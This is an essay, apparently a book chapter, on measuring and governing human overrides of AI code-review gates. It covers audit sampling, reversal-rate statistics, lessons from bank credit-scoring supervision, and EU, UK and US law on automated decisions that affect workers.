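Ben Green argues that policymakers rely on human oversight without evidence that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviews 41 policies and concludes that people cannot do what most of the policies require. He also objects that these policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can point to the human who is supposed to catch the mistakes. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show that the planned oversight works before relying on it.

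Green is writing about governments, which can impose an algorithm on people who can't avoid it, but his second objection also applies at work. A company might let a poor AI reviewer block code because "engineers can always override it", even though fear or lack of time means they seldom do. But his evidence doesn't justify removing the override, since that would leave every wrong block in place. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets a more useful standard, which is that oversight should reduce both the risks from the AI and the risks that human intervention adds.

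The evidence for particular improvements is weaker than the evidence that people overrule badly. Several proposals aim to reduce the number of alarms, for instance by ranking them by severity or adapting them to the patient. *Integrating clinical decision support systems* says that such methods have proved feasible only in studies at single sites. The low override rate for genetic alerts about patients with no record of the drug is encouraging, but that study didn't compare them with ordinary alerts.

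Context can matter as much as the machine's prediction. Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI predictions didn't make radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also received information about the patient's situation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing a confident wrong answer. Whoever decides on an override should therefore see what calls the code and where its data comes from, and preferably form a view before reading the AI's verdict.

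Training may help most by making people more consistent. Angelova and colleagues discuss research on forecasting tournaments, where the methods that improved people's forecasts worked mainly by reducing random variation in their judgements, and less by adding information or removing bias. The weaker bail judges were also inconsistent, because irrelevant events changed their decisions. A team could have everyone who grants overrides answer the same few questions about each finding, such as which fact the reviewer lacked and who has checked it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends training people on cases in which the machine is known to be wrong. A gate owner can take these cases from old blocks, but should mix in some blocks that were right so that people don't just learn to overrule the machine.

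It also helps if someone on the project is responsible for security. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* describes interviews and observations in which developers engaged far more with security warnings when their project had a dedicated security engineer or a team member who took on that role. Projects that appoint such a person may already care more about security. Still, an engineer who is unsure about a finding can ask that person, and if they decide on the override together, they share the blame.

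The same book on data governance says that people must not lose their careers for overriding in a workplace that measures them by how much they process. A company could promise not to punish an engineer for an override that turns out badly if the engineer gave an honest, checkable reason at the time. It would also have to ask engineers about wrong blocks they left in place. Otherwise, an engineer who lets the shop lose \$3,000 of orders will still look more careful than one who tried to prevent the loss.

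## Measuring whether the gate and its exceptions work

The number of overrides doesn't show whether a gate works, because the log records what people decided and not whether the work was faulty. Engineers may rarely override a gate because it is nearly always right, or because they are afraid to challenge it. If they override it hundreds of times, they may be careful or exhausted.

### The same override rate with different results

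In an invented example, a company larger than the shop has a gate that checks 2,000 pull requests in a month, 80 of which contain a serious defect. The gate blocks 60 of those 80 and also 96 sound changes, so its precision is 60 out of 156, or 38%.

If engineers lift 75% of the wrong blocks and 10% of the right ones, 54 defects stay blocked and 24 wrong blocks remain. If they lift 75% of both, the same 24 wrong blocks remain but only 15 defects stay blocked, so the overrides have hollowed out the gate. People whose work is sound would notice no difference, because they get past the gate equally often in both cases.

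The total override rate is 50% in the first case and 75% in the second, so a manager might hope to spot a hollow gate by its high rate. But engineers who lift half the blocks of each kind also have a rate of 50%:

| How engineers override | Wrong blocks lifted | Right blocks lifted | Total overrides | Defects still stopped | Wrong blocks standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selectively | 75% | 10% | 78 | 54 | 24 |
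| Mostly regardless | 75% | 75% | 117 | 15 | 24 |
| By coin toss | 50% | 50% | 78 | 30 | 48 |

The selective engineers and the coin-tossers make the same number of overrides, 78, but the coin-tossers release five times as many defects and leave twice as many sound changes blocked.

To tell them apart, the company can have someone check whether the blocks were wrong in a random sample of lifted blocks and another of standing ones. Among selective engineers, 92% of the lifted blocks were wrong, compared with 31% of those still standing. When people lift right and wrong blocks at the same rate, 62% are wrong in both groups, whatever that rate is. Thirty blocks from each group would be enough here. If the groups were alike, the samples would seldom differ by more than 25 percentage points by chance, and the selective engineers' gap is about 60. At half an hour a block, judging all 60 takes 30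 hours, so a company might do it once a quarter.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

As with the platforms' figures, the reversal rate, which is the share of appealed blocks that the judge lifts, equals the error rate only if people appeal right and wrong decisions equally often. It therefore isn't a reliable substitute for the sampling, even though each appeal already produces a second judgement.

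Let $q$ be the share of all blocks that are wrong. Let $a_w$ be the share of wrong blocks that authors appeal, and $a_r$ the share of right ones. Suppose the hearings are perfect, so the judge lifts every wrong block and no right one. The reversal rate $R$ is then the number of wrong blocks under appeal divided by the number of all blocks under appeal:

$$R = \frac{q\,a_w}{q\,a_w + (1-q)\,a_r}$$

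Suppose 10% of blocks are wrong. If authors appeal half of the wrong blocks and 5% of the right ones, the reversal rate is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.045), or 53%. If they appeal both kinds equally often, the reversal rate is 10%, even though the gate is equally accurate in both cases.

The relationship is easier to see in odds, the ratio of a probability to its opposite:

$$\frac{R}{1-R} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{a_w}{a_r}$$

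To estimate the gate's error rate from reversals, the gate owner needs to know how likely people are to appeal wrong decisions compared with right ones, and the appeal records don't contain that information. For example, social media platforms reverse 30% of the decisions that users appeal. That would imply an error rate of 30% across all decisions if users were equally likely to appeal right and wrong ones, but only about 4% if they were ten times as likely to appeal wrong ones.

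Judges in real hearings also make mistakes. If a judge upholds a fifth of the wrong blocks and lifts a tenth of the correct ones, the share of appeals that end in reversal falls from 53% to 47%. When people appeal wrong and correct blocks at the same rate, the same errors raise that share from 10% to 17%, and more than half of the reversals lift correct blocks.

A rising reversal rate can even be a good sign. If the company persuades nervous junior engineers to speak up, and authors now appeal 80% of wrong blocks instead of 50%, the reversal rate rises from 53% to 64%. The gate hasn't changed, but fewer wrong blocks go unchallenged. A manager with a target for reducing reversals could meet it by discouraging junior engineers from appealing.

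### Checking what nobody disputed

The remedy is to judge a random sample of the blocks that nobody challenged. The sample has to include changes that authors altered to satisfy the gate, because adding a redundant check looks the same as making a real repair. It also has to include abandoned pull requests, because an author may have given up on sound work.

Auditors should see the code as it stood when the gate blocked it, and shouldn't learn what happened next until they have given a verdict. If they know that the author complied, they may take that as evidence that the block was right, and knowing that someone overrode or appealed the block may also sway them. The team can then match the verdicts with the appeal records to estimate $a_w$ and $a_r$, and see how many wrongly blocked authors didn't appeal.

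Two auditors should judge some of the same blocks independently, given how hard OpenAI's hired experts found such judgements. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_{\text{observed}} - P_{\text{chance}}}{1 - P_{\text{chance}}}$$

If two auditors each judge 60% of blocks to be wrong, they would agree on 52% of blocks by chance. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) reports a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.75 for two people who classified AI reviewers' comments. For these auditors, the same kappa would mean agreeing on 88% of blocks. If they agree much less often than that, the company should improve its definition of a defect before it draws conclusions about the gate.

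#### Work that the gate let through

The 20 defects that the gate missed can't be found through appeals or audits of blocks, because no author complains that her work got through. Someone also has to review passed work, which takes more effort because serious defects are rare there. About 1 in 92 of the 1,844 pull requests that the gate passed has one. A random sample of 100 would contain about one defective pull request on average, and roughly a third of such samples would contain none.

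The company can audit a larger share of the changes that are more likely to contain defects. Suppose a risk score places 15 of the 20 missed defects among the riskiest tenth of passed changes. By reading half of that tenth, about 92 changes, careful auditors would find seven or eight of those 15 defects. They should still read some low-risk changes, since the score may miss some defects, and weight the results by the share of each group they read. If they read one low-risk change in 20, each defect they find there represents about 20.

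Another option is to plant faults in copies of old changes and count how many the gate catches. Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI uses artificial cases to test the system that reviews its agents' actions because real traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Planting faults produces a large sample with little effort, but the sample includes only faults that somebody thought to plant.

Trębacz and colleagues met a similar limit when they tested OpenAI's code reviewer on faults that people had already confirmed. The test couldn't show whether any new fault the reviewer reported was real. When they gave the reviewer less computation, its detection rate fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. A company that limits its gate's computation should therefore sample AI-written changes separately.

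### How lenders track overrides in both directions

Banks faced these problems long before software teams did. A bank that uses credit scoring sets a cut-off score, but its staff sometimes approve an applicant below it (a low-side override) or refuse one above it (a high-side override). The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, recommended these measures:

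$$\text{low-side rate} = \frac{\text{approved below the cut-off}}{\text{all applicants below the cut-off}} \qquad \text{high-side rate} = \frac{\text{refused above the cut-off}}{\text{all applicants above the cut-off}}$$

For a gate, the low-side rate is the share of blocks that people lift, and the high-side rate is the share of passed changes that a person stops anyway. Most discussion of AI gates concerns only lifted blocks, but stopping a passed change can reveal a fault the gate missed, without the team having to run an audit. If the company lets the AI's approval replace human review, the high-side rate falls to zero because people no longer read the changes the gate passes.

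The override rate depends heavily on the denominator. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), from the agency that insures American bank deposits, also lists a general rate that divides all overrides by all applicants. Suppose that reviewers in the 2,000-change example stop 46 of the changes the gate passed, in addition to the 78 blocks that selective engineers lift. The low-side rate is 50%, the high-side rate is 2.5%, and the general rate is 6.2%. A dashboard that displays only the general rate would make the gate look almost undisputed, even though engineers lift half of its blocks.

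Banks can also hide overrides through how they define them. Some had analysts decide every case that scored within a band, such as 190 to 210, and then left those cases out of their override figures. The OCC considered this inappropriate and wanted banks to use the upper score, 210, as the cut-off for the analysis. Human judgement matters most in marginal cases, so leaving them out removes the best evidence on how well the analysts and the score perform. A gate that holds uncertain findings for a security engineer has a similar band. If she releases 90% of the held changes, those releases belong in the override figures, even if nobody formally recorded them as overrides.

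#### How many overrides are too many

The supervisors' documents set no official limit on override rates. The OCC's 1996 handbook, *Credit Card Lending*, told examiners to question rates above the level that the scoring system's own manual called reasonable. The 1997 bulletin told banks to set their own maximum. An undated answer on BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, passes on "word on the street" that examiners used a guideline of 10%, but warns that this figure doesn't appear in the examination procedures. The answer also doesn't specify which override rate the guideline applies to. The company in the example would be well below 10% on its general rate but far above it on its low-side rate.

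There were good reasons not to set a fixed override rate. The OCC accepted that a suitable rate depends on the product and on whether the score decides cases or only informs an analyst. It also expected more overrides while staff were getting used to a new system. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* treats frequent overrides as a sign that the score doesn't match the lender's own policies, in which case the score is at fault, not the people overruling it.

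A high override rate is a reason to audit the overrides, but it can't replace the audit. Engineers who override selectively lift half of all blocks, yet the gate still stops 54 of the 60 defects it found. Supervisors were less careful when they equated many overrides with having no cut-off, as the FDIC (2024) does in its chapter on scoring.

Examiners also worry when a bank has no exceptions. According to the FDIC, the lending policy may then be too vague for anything to count as breaking it. A gate's rule can be too vague in the same way. If the rule is to block "clearly dangerous" code, the reviewer can interpret it so narrowly that the gate never stops anything anyone wants to ship. A low override rate can therefore result from a vague rule as well as from fear.

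The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the 1997 bulletin in April 2026, and the FDIC's chapters date from 2007. The replacement, published in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, sets no override measures or limits, isn't enforceable, and excludes generative and agentic AI. Where a model relies on expert judgement, the new guidance recommends comparing results with real outcomes to assess the quality of that judgement. The older documents are still useful for working out how to count overrides, but nobody should cite them as current requirements.

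#### Following the overridden work

The 1997 bulletin sorted overrides into three kinds. Policy overrides apply a special rule for certain applications, informational overrides rely on a fact the score leaves out, and intuitive overrides rest on "gut feeling". Banks had to track how loans performed under each kind of override and phase out overrides that hadn't proved effective.

Overrides of a gate can be sorted the same way. An exemption for test files is a policy override, one supported by a link to the upstream service is informational, and one justified by "looks fine to me" is intuitive. The evidence from bail judges suggests that informational overrides should turn out best, but a company can check this by tracking later reverts, repairs and incidents for each kind.

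The FDIC expects banks to compare exception loans with loans made within the guidelines, but a similar comparison between overridden and passed work can mislead. Overridden work will usually be worse than passed work, because the gate is more likely to block a faulty change than a sound one. It is fairer to compare overridden work with other work that the gate blocked. Among the selective engineers, 6 of the 78 overridden changes (8%) contain a serious defect, whereas 38% would have been faulty if the engineers had picked blocks to lift at random. A manager who looked only at the changes that the gate passed, of which 1% are faulty, would find overridden changes about seven times as likely to be faulty and could easily conclude that engineers were abusing the override.

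A bank makes this comparison by marking each exception loan with a code, and it often keeps the code after the problem is gone. A software team could likewise keep a permanent record of the override with the change, so that someone who later repairs the search function can see that it shipped despite a security finding.

The harm from a bad override can also take a long time to appear. The OCC noted that it could take 18 to 24 months before a borrower's creditworthiness became apparent. An attacker may take longer than that to find an unchecked database query, or may find it and leave no trace, so a quarter with no known incidents doesn't prove that an override was right. Override notices create the opposite bias, because people who receive one watch that change more closely and find faults they would have missed elsewhere. Inspecting a sample of the overridden code avoids both problems.

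A gate owner can check whether a block was right by having someone read the blocked code, or by running it in a test environment, without releasing it to customers. This gives software teams a big advantage over lenders, who can't find out whether an applicant they refused would have repaid. Lending to likely defaulters just to learn would be expensive, so the people who build scoring models fill the gap with assumptions, a practice known as reject inference.

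#### Who gets the exceptions

Bank examiners also looked at who benefited from overrides, because a fair score gives little protection if staff make exceptions mainly for applicants of one race. Under the 1997 bulletin, they could compare applicants approved by override with refused applicants from a protected group who had similar scores. The Office of Thrift Supervision's *Examination Handbook* (2007) listed the numbers of high-side and low-side overrides of each type among the records to request.

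A gate owner can use the same comparison for teams and levels of seniority, but should include only blocks that auditors judged to be wrong. If people lift 60% of all blocks on senior engineers' work and 30% of those on junior engineers' work, the difference might be fair, if the gate misjudges senior engineers more often because they write more unusual code. But if people lift 80% of the seniors' wrong blocks and 30% of the juniors', the gate's mistakes are corrected much less often for juniors.

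Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation*, written for lenders, recommends comparing the size of exceptions as well as their frequency. In software, one team may get a single finding lifted while another gets its whole project exempted, yet each adds one to a count of overrides. Small teams may have only a few wrong blocks a month, so the owner should combine several months of data before suspecting favouritism.

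### Counting a warning as false when nobody acts on it

Auditing is slow, and Google found a quicker measure for static analysis, which looks for faults in code without running it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), by Caitlin Sadowski, Edward Aftandilian and colleagues, describes counting a warning as an "effective false positive" if developers take no positive action after seeing it. A warning about a real fault counts against the tool if developers don't understand the message and ignore it, but a mistaken warning doesn't if a developer changes the code anyway to make it clearer.

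Google wanted fewer than 10% effective false positives from checks that appear during code review. Developers could mark a warning as not useful, and the team in charge would turn off an analysis that drew too many complaints until its writers improved it. The standard was stricter for checks that stopped code from compiling, which should never stop correct code.

This rule puts the burden on the person who wrote the check. A warning can go away without anyone proving that developers were wrong to ignore it. The rule also prevents a tool's owner from defending a useless check as technically correct.

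The result depends heavily on how a team counts comments that get no response. At OpenAI, authors leave their code unchanged after 47% of the AI reviewer's comments, but over 80% of the reactions people post to its comments are positive. The reviewer looks far over Google's limit by the first measure and close to it by the second. Chowdhury and Ferdous cite a large analysis in which developers addressed 60% of human reviewers' comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of those from AI review agents. Some of that gap may be due to bad comments, and some may arise because ignoring a bot offends no one.

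Chowdhury and Ferdous tried to measure the quality of review comments from their text. In 98 open-source pull requests that only AI agents had reviewed and that their authors or maintainers had closed without merging, they counted comments with keywords for matters such as crashes, security holes and performance. For 12 of the 13 agents, fewer than 60% of comments on average contained such keywords. Chowdhury and Ferdous conclude that noisy comments contribute to abandonment, but they didn't measure the comments on merged pull requests, which might have been just as noisy. Human reviewers may also have skipped these changes because nobody wanted them. The study is better evidence that many comments concern minor matters than that such comments cause people to abandon pull requests.

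#### Why the measure fails once the tool can block

Google's measure has the same weakness as OpenAI's rate of changes, because authors act on nearly every finding once the tool can block their work. Effective false positives may suddenly fall almost to zero even though the tool has not improved.

A gate owner can still measure how often authors act on findings by choice if a random tenth of the less serious ones appear as comments instead of blocking work. If authors act on only 30% of the comments about missing log entries, the blocks on the other nine-tenths are probably forcing many changes that authors don't think worth making. The calculation of when to block also needs the share of correct findings that authors would act on anyway. Auditors can estimate this by judging which comments were correct and counting how many of those led to a change. The experiment would be reckless for a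 flaw that could expose customers' data, so the owner has to rely on audits for those findings.

### Changing the gate in response

Teams should use the results to adjust each rule separately, because a single precision figure averages rules that need different thresholds. With the invented costs from earlier, the gate should block over a missing log entry only if it is at least 75% sure, but over the database flaw if it is at least 5% sure. If audits find 38% precision for both rules, the log entry rule should only leave a comment, while the database rule should continue to block.

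Google's limit would take that power away from both. Each wrong block makes people take the next one less seriously, including blocks under other rules. The limit does account for this effect, which the cost calculation omits. A reasonable compromise is to apply a fixed limit to ordinary rules and have a named person justify every severe rule that exceeds it.

The owner shouldn't react to a handful of cases. Even if 80% of a rule's blocks are correct, a sample of five will include at least two wrong ones about a quarter of the time. Changes to the gate also need a dated record. The OCC recommended that banks keep a log of events that might have affected a score's performance, such as a new lending strategy. For an AI gate, the log should include every new model version and every edit to its instructions, since otherwise a fall in precision is hard to trace to its cause.

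#### When a new threshold is enough

The OCC's bulletin explains how to tell whether an underperforming scoring model needs a new cut-off or a replacement. In its example, a score of 200 once meant 60 good accounts for every bad one, and later only 30. Higher scores still meant lower risk, so the model ranked people as well as before, and a bank could restore its old loss rate by raising the cut-off. If the odds hardly improve as the score rises, the model no longer separates good applicants from bad ones, and the bank may need a new model.

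Suppose an AI reviewer gives each finding a confidence score from 1 to 10. Findings scored 8 used to be right 80% of the time but are now right only 60% of the time, while those scored 9 are right 80% of the time. The gate owner can restore the old standard by raising the blocking threshold from 8 to 9. But if findings scored 9 are right no more often than those scored 6, a higher threshold will reduce the number of blocks without making them more accurate. The company then needs to give the reviewer better information, such as access to neighbouring services, or replace it.

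The audit samples also show which part of the arrangement needs changing:

| What the audits find | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Lifted blocks are mostly wrong, standing ones mostly right | the gate repeats certain mistakes | correct the rules behind the commonest wrong blocks |
| Lifted and standing blocks are wrong equally often | people override without judging the finding | require checkable evidence for an override |
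| Few overrides, but many standing blocks are wrong | objecting is too slow or too risky | speed up appeals and protect people who object |
| Passed work contains many serious defects | the gate misses too much | add checks or send more work to human reviewers |

A company should never give a gate more authority just because people seldom override it. It should first audit the blocks that people did not override. If the AI will replace human reviewers, it should also first audit the work the gate let through.

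#### Learning from overrides without copying them

Each entry in an override log pairs a finding with a person's verdict, so the owner could train the reviewer on these verdicts or put past overrides in its instructions as examples of what to let through. Either way, the reviewer would learn most from whoever overrides most.

Suppose one team accounts for 40 of the 156 blocks, 25 of them wrong and 15 right, and overrides all 40 out of habit. Everyone else overrides 20 of the remaining 116. Two-thirds of the overrides then come from one team, so a model trained to predict overrides can do so most reliably by recognising that team's code, and it stops blocking the team's work. Total overrides fall from 60 to 20 and the override rate from 38% to 17%, which looks like a success, but the 15 defects that used to be blocked now ship without anyone having to decide to let them through.

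Careful engineers' releases can also bias the model if the owner trains it on what happened to shipped code. Only 8% of the changes that selective engineers release are faulty, because they release a change when they have information that the gate lacks. Across all blocked changes, 38% were faulty. A model trained only on the flagged code and its good outcomes may therefore treat such code as usually safe, and pass similar code from an engineer who has no upstream service to protect her. The FDIC warns that adding managers' judgement to a scoring model can seriously compromise later validation, and this is one way it can happen.

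It is safer to update the model with blocks that auditors have judged, chosen at random from those that people lifted, appealed, obeyed or abandoned. The owner can remove authors' and teams' names, limit how many cases come from any one team, and include the fact that settled each case, so that the model learns to look for the upstream check instead of trusting whoever mentioned it. The owner should also keep some audited cases out of the training and the instructions, and test the new version on those. Its score on cases it was given the answers to won't show how it will judge new pull requests.

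## What the law requires when a gate affects workers

An employer can decide which code it ships, so the shop's engineer has no general legal right to have her change merged. Her legal position changes if the company uses blocks to make decisions about her, such as what she is paid, what work she gets or whether she keeps her job.

Suppose the shop counts each engineer's blocks every quarter and withholds a bonus from whoever has the most. Suppose also that the engineer had 12 blocks, eight of them wrong, and a colleague had six, one of them wrong. The colleague submitted more faulty changes, five against the engineer's four, but the engineer loses the bonus. To get it back, she would have to contest eight old blocks. If she got past most of them by adding a redundant check, the log records those blocks as faults she repaired.

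In 2020, a court in Bologna, Italy, ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo over a score with a similar weakness, as described in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Deliveroo's system gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. It didn't account for the reasons for an absence, much as the shop's count doesn't account for whether a block was right.

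### Decisions that a machine makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. If the company relies on the contract or her consent, she can give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. An employee's consent is a weak basis, because she can hardly refuse her employer.

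A block that delays a merge until the next day almost certainly affects the engineer too little to qualify. Losing a bonus might qualify, and losing her job would. But a manager usually approves both, so the company can argue that the decision wasn't fully automated.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA supplied the score and a bank refused the loan. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise the agency could deny making a decision, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

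SCHUFA sold its scores to other companies, so a court would have to extend this reasoning to a count that the shop keeps for itself, or find that the manager's signature was a formality. Either way, if managers had withheld the bonus from 49 of the 50 engineers with the most blocks, the shop would need records showing that they had examined the blocks first. Such a low rate of disagreement would count against the employer here, though a gate owner might find it reassuring.

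In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking this rule and for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. This happened between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed. It denies that it ever automated permanent removals and says that the suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

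The decision covered temporary suspensions, during which drivers lost their income from Uber. A salaried engineer is still paid while a gate blocks her merge, but a freelancer whose client pays on merging is not. So even a short block could significantly affect such a freelancer.

This route is unlikely to provide a quick remedy. The French data protection authority received the drivers' collective complaint in 2020, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), and the fine came six years later.

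### The AI Act's duty of oversight

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems intended to make decisions about promotion, dismissal or the terms of someone's work, to allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, or to evaluate workers' performance.

Under Article 14, the supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation.

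This power belongs to the overseer, who might be the engineer's manager, and doesn't give the engineer an appeal. It also applies to the assessment of her work, not to the merge. The shop could keep an absolute block on code that publishes customers' records and still comply, as long as a manager can disregard the block when deciding on her bonus.

A reviewer that only checks code is probably not high-risk, because its supplier didn't intend it to evaluate people. That changes if the shop uses its findings in performance reviews. Even a simple count of blocks relies on an AI system, because an AI reviewer produced every item in the count.

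A company that gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose takes on the supplier's duties under Article 25. The original supplier normally has to help by providing technical documentation and describing known failures. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, exempts suppliers that clearly specified that customers must not turn their system into a high-risk one. A company could therefore become responsible for testing and documenting an AI reviewer it didn't build, without the supplier's help.

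None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Fisher Phillips' *EU Overhauls AI Act Just Before Key Deadline* explains that employers were due to comply in August 2026. The amendment moved the date for employment systems to 2 December 2027. The stated reasons are late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. Even then, a private company's existing system will be covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. A gate owner who replaces the underlying model every few months may well make such a change, perhaps without noticing its legal effect.

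One modest duty already applies to an ordinary code gate. Companies that supply or use AI must take measures to support "AI literacy" among the staff who operate it, taking into account the people it will be used on. The amended wording doesn't require companies to guarantee any particular level of literacy. Training staff on past blocks before they decide on overrides would be a sensible way to meet this duty.

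### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is the law that comes closest to giving workers a right of appeal against a gate. It covers people who find paid work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers, and can also cover programmers.

Suppose a programmer in Milan takes small coding jobs through a website that matches freelancers with companies. An AI reviewer checks each submission, and the website doesn't pay for work that the reviewer rejects. A block therefore reduces her pay directly, rather than through a performance review.

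If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the directive presumes that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Its rules on automated systems protect her whether she is an employee or self-employed. They also cover systems that only support a human decision, so the platform can't avoid them by having someone sign off on each rejection. Article 22 of the GDPR is much easier to avoid that way.

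#### Explanation, reasons and review

What the website owes her depends on what it does after the block:

| The website's decision | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| It asks for a correction, with no significant effect on her | general information that it uses automated systems for such decisions |
| It offers her fewer jobs because of her past blocks | an explanation, and a review if she asks for one |
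| It refuses to pay for the work | the same, plus written reasons no later than the day the refusal takes effect |
| It suspends her account | the same as for refused payment, and a human being must make the decision |

The platform must also name a contact person with whom she can discuss the facts and reasons. That person must have the necessary competence, training and authority, so a help desk that can only repeat the notice does not qualify. If she asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a written reply that is "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated".

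If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision", or compensate her if it can't. Read literally, this means the correction can be due before the platform replies to her request for a review. If she asks five days after the refusal, the correction is due by day 14, but the reply may not arrive until day 19. The directive also requires the platform to prevent similar decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it.

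A two-week wait is tolerable in a dispute over pay. A more serious limitation is that the duty to correct applies only if her rights were infringed. A mistaken finding about her code might not infringe any right unless her contract entitles her to payment for sound work. She would still get reasons and a reply, which she could use to claim the money under the contract.

The right to explanation and review does not cover some self-employed people who offer goods or services to consumers through a platform, because a 2019 EU regulation treats them as "business users". The programmer in Milan works for companies, so this exclusion should not affect her.

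#### Protection for people who object

The directive also protects people who might otherwise let a block stand for fear of blame. The people who oversee the automated systems must have the authority to override decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. Member states must also protect workers who complain from retaliation. If a worker loses her contract and presents facts suggesting that her complaint was the reason, the platform generally has to prove that there was another reason.

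These protections make it safer to override or appeal, but they don't improve anyone's judgement. To do that, the directive requires the platform to evaluate how automated decisions affect workers at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. The platform may change an AI reviewer's model several times between evaluations, and an annual average could hide a bad month after an update.

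Workers and their representatives must also receive information about the main factors in automated decisions, how much each factor counts, and the grounds for refusing payment. The platform must give them updated information before it makes changes that affect working conditions. Representatives can choose an expert to help them examine a new system, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's costs if they are proportionate. These rights give workers a chance to challenge a rule before it blocks anyone.

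#### Why most software employees fall outside it

A company counts as a digital labour platform only if it provides a service at least partly by electronic means, does so at a customer's request, organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them.

The online shop meets the first two and perhaps the fourth. But its customers are buying goods, not the organisation of individual engineers' work. Most software companies that sell a product are in the same position, however much power they give their gates.

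An agency is harder to classify if it takes programming orders through a website, divides them among programmers and monitors their work automatically. It may meet all four conditions even if its managers have never thought of it as a platform.

National governments could extend the rules to ordinary employees, but Germany does not currently plan to apply them beyond platform work, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

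#### Who has put it into law

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* ("Only four countries met the deadline"), reports that Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia.

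The other 23 are at very different stages. Haász reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic have met parts of the directive, and that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status. The main Czech provisions should take effect on 1 January 2027 (Szabová, 2026, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the start of December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

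A directive is an instruction to governments, so until a country passes a law to implement it, a worker there generally can't enforce it against a private company in court. Judges should still interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can. The programmer in Milan can therefore use her new rights now, while one in Berlin has to rely on the GDPR, her contract and existing German employment law.

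The Court of Justice can fine governments that implement directives late. Germany received a €34 million fine in 2025 for delaying a directive on whistle-blowers, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions also fear some countries will use the new legislation to weaken existing labour law. The platform work directive says that it is not a valid ground for reducing the protection platform workers already have.

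### Britain and the United States

Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies there can generally automate significant decisions entirely, with tighter limits if they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell the person about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. The rules apply when a decision involves no "meaningful human involvement", so they would probably still apply if a manager signed the shop's bonus list without reading it.

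The United States has no general federal equivalent, and state laws differ. California applies its employment discrimination law to automated systems under regulations that took effect in October 2025. An engineer could use them if the gate wrongly blocked one ethnic group's work more often and her employer based bonuses on the number of blocks, but not merely because the gate wrongly blocked her code.

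California's privacy regulator has gone further, with rules for larger businesses that use automated technology in place of human judgement for significant decisions, including decisions about pay, the allocation of work and dismissal. These businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Workers must receive notice beforehand and can ask how the system reached its result. They can also opt out, unless the business offers an appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. Human involvement exempts a business from these duties only if the person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

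In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a separate bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

Colorado's 2024 AI act was designed to give people reasons for adverse decisions in areas such as employment, a chance to correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. Because the law is unsettled, an employer in Colorado should check the current text and dates before designing an appeal process around it.

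### What employers, works councils and contracts can add

These laws leave most of the design of an ordinary code gate to the employer. They don't set a minimum precision for its blocks or require an answer before a release. An employer can also avoid many of the legal problems by not using the gate's records in decisions about people. This would also help the gate work as intended, because an engineer whose bonus depends on her number of blocks has a reason to avoid the old code that triggers them, or the gate altogether.

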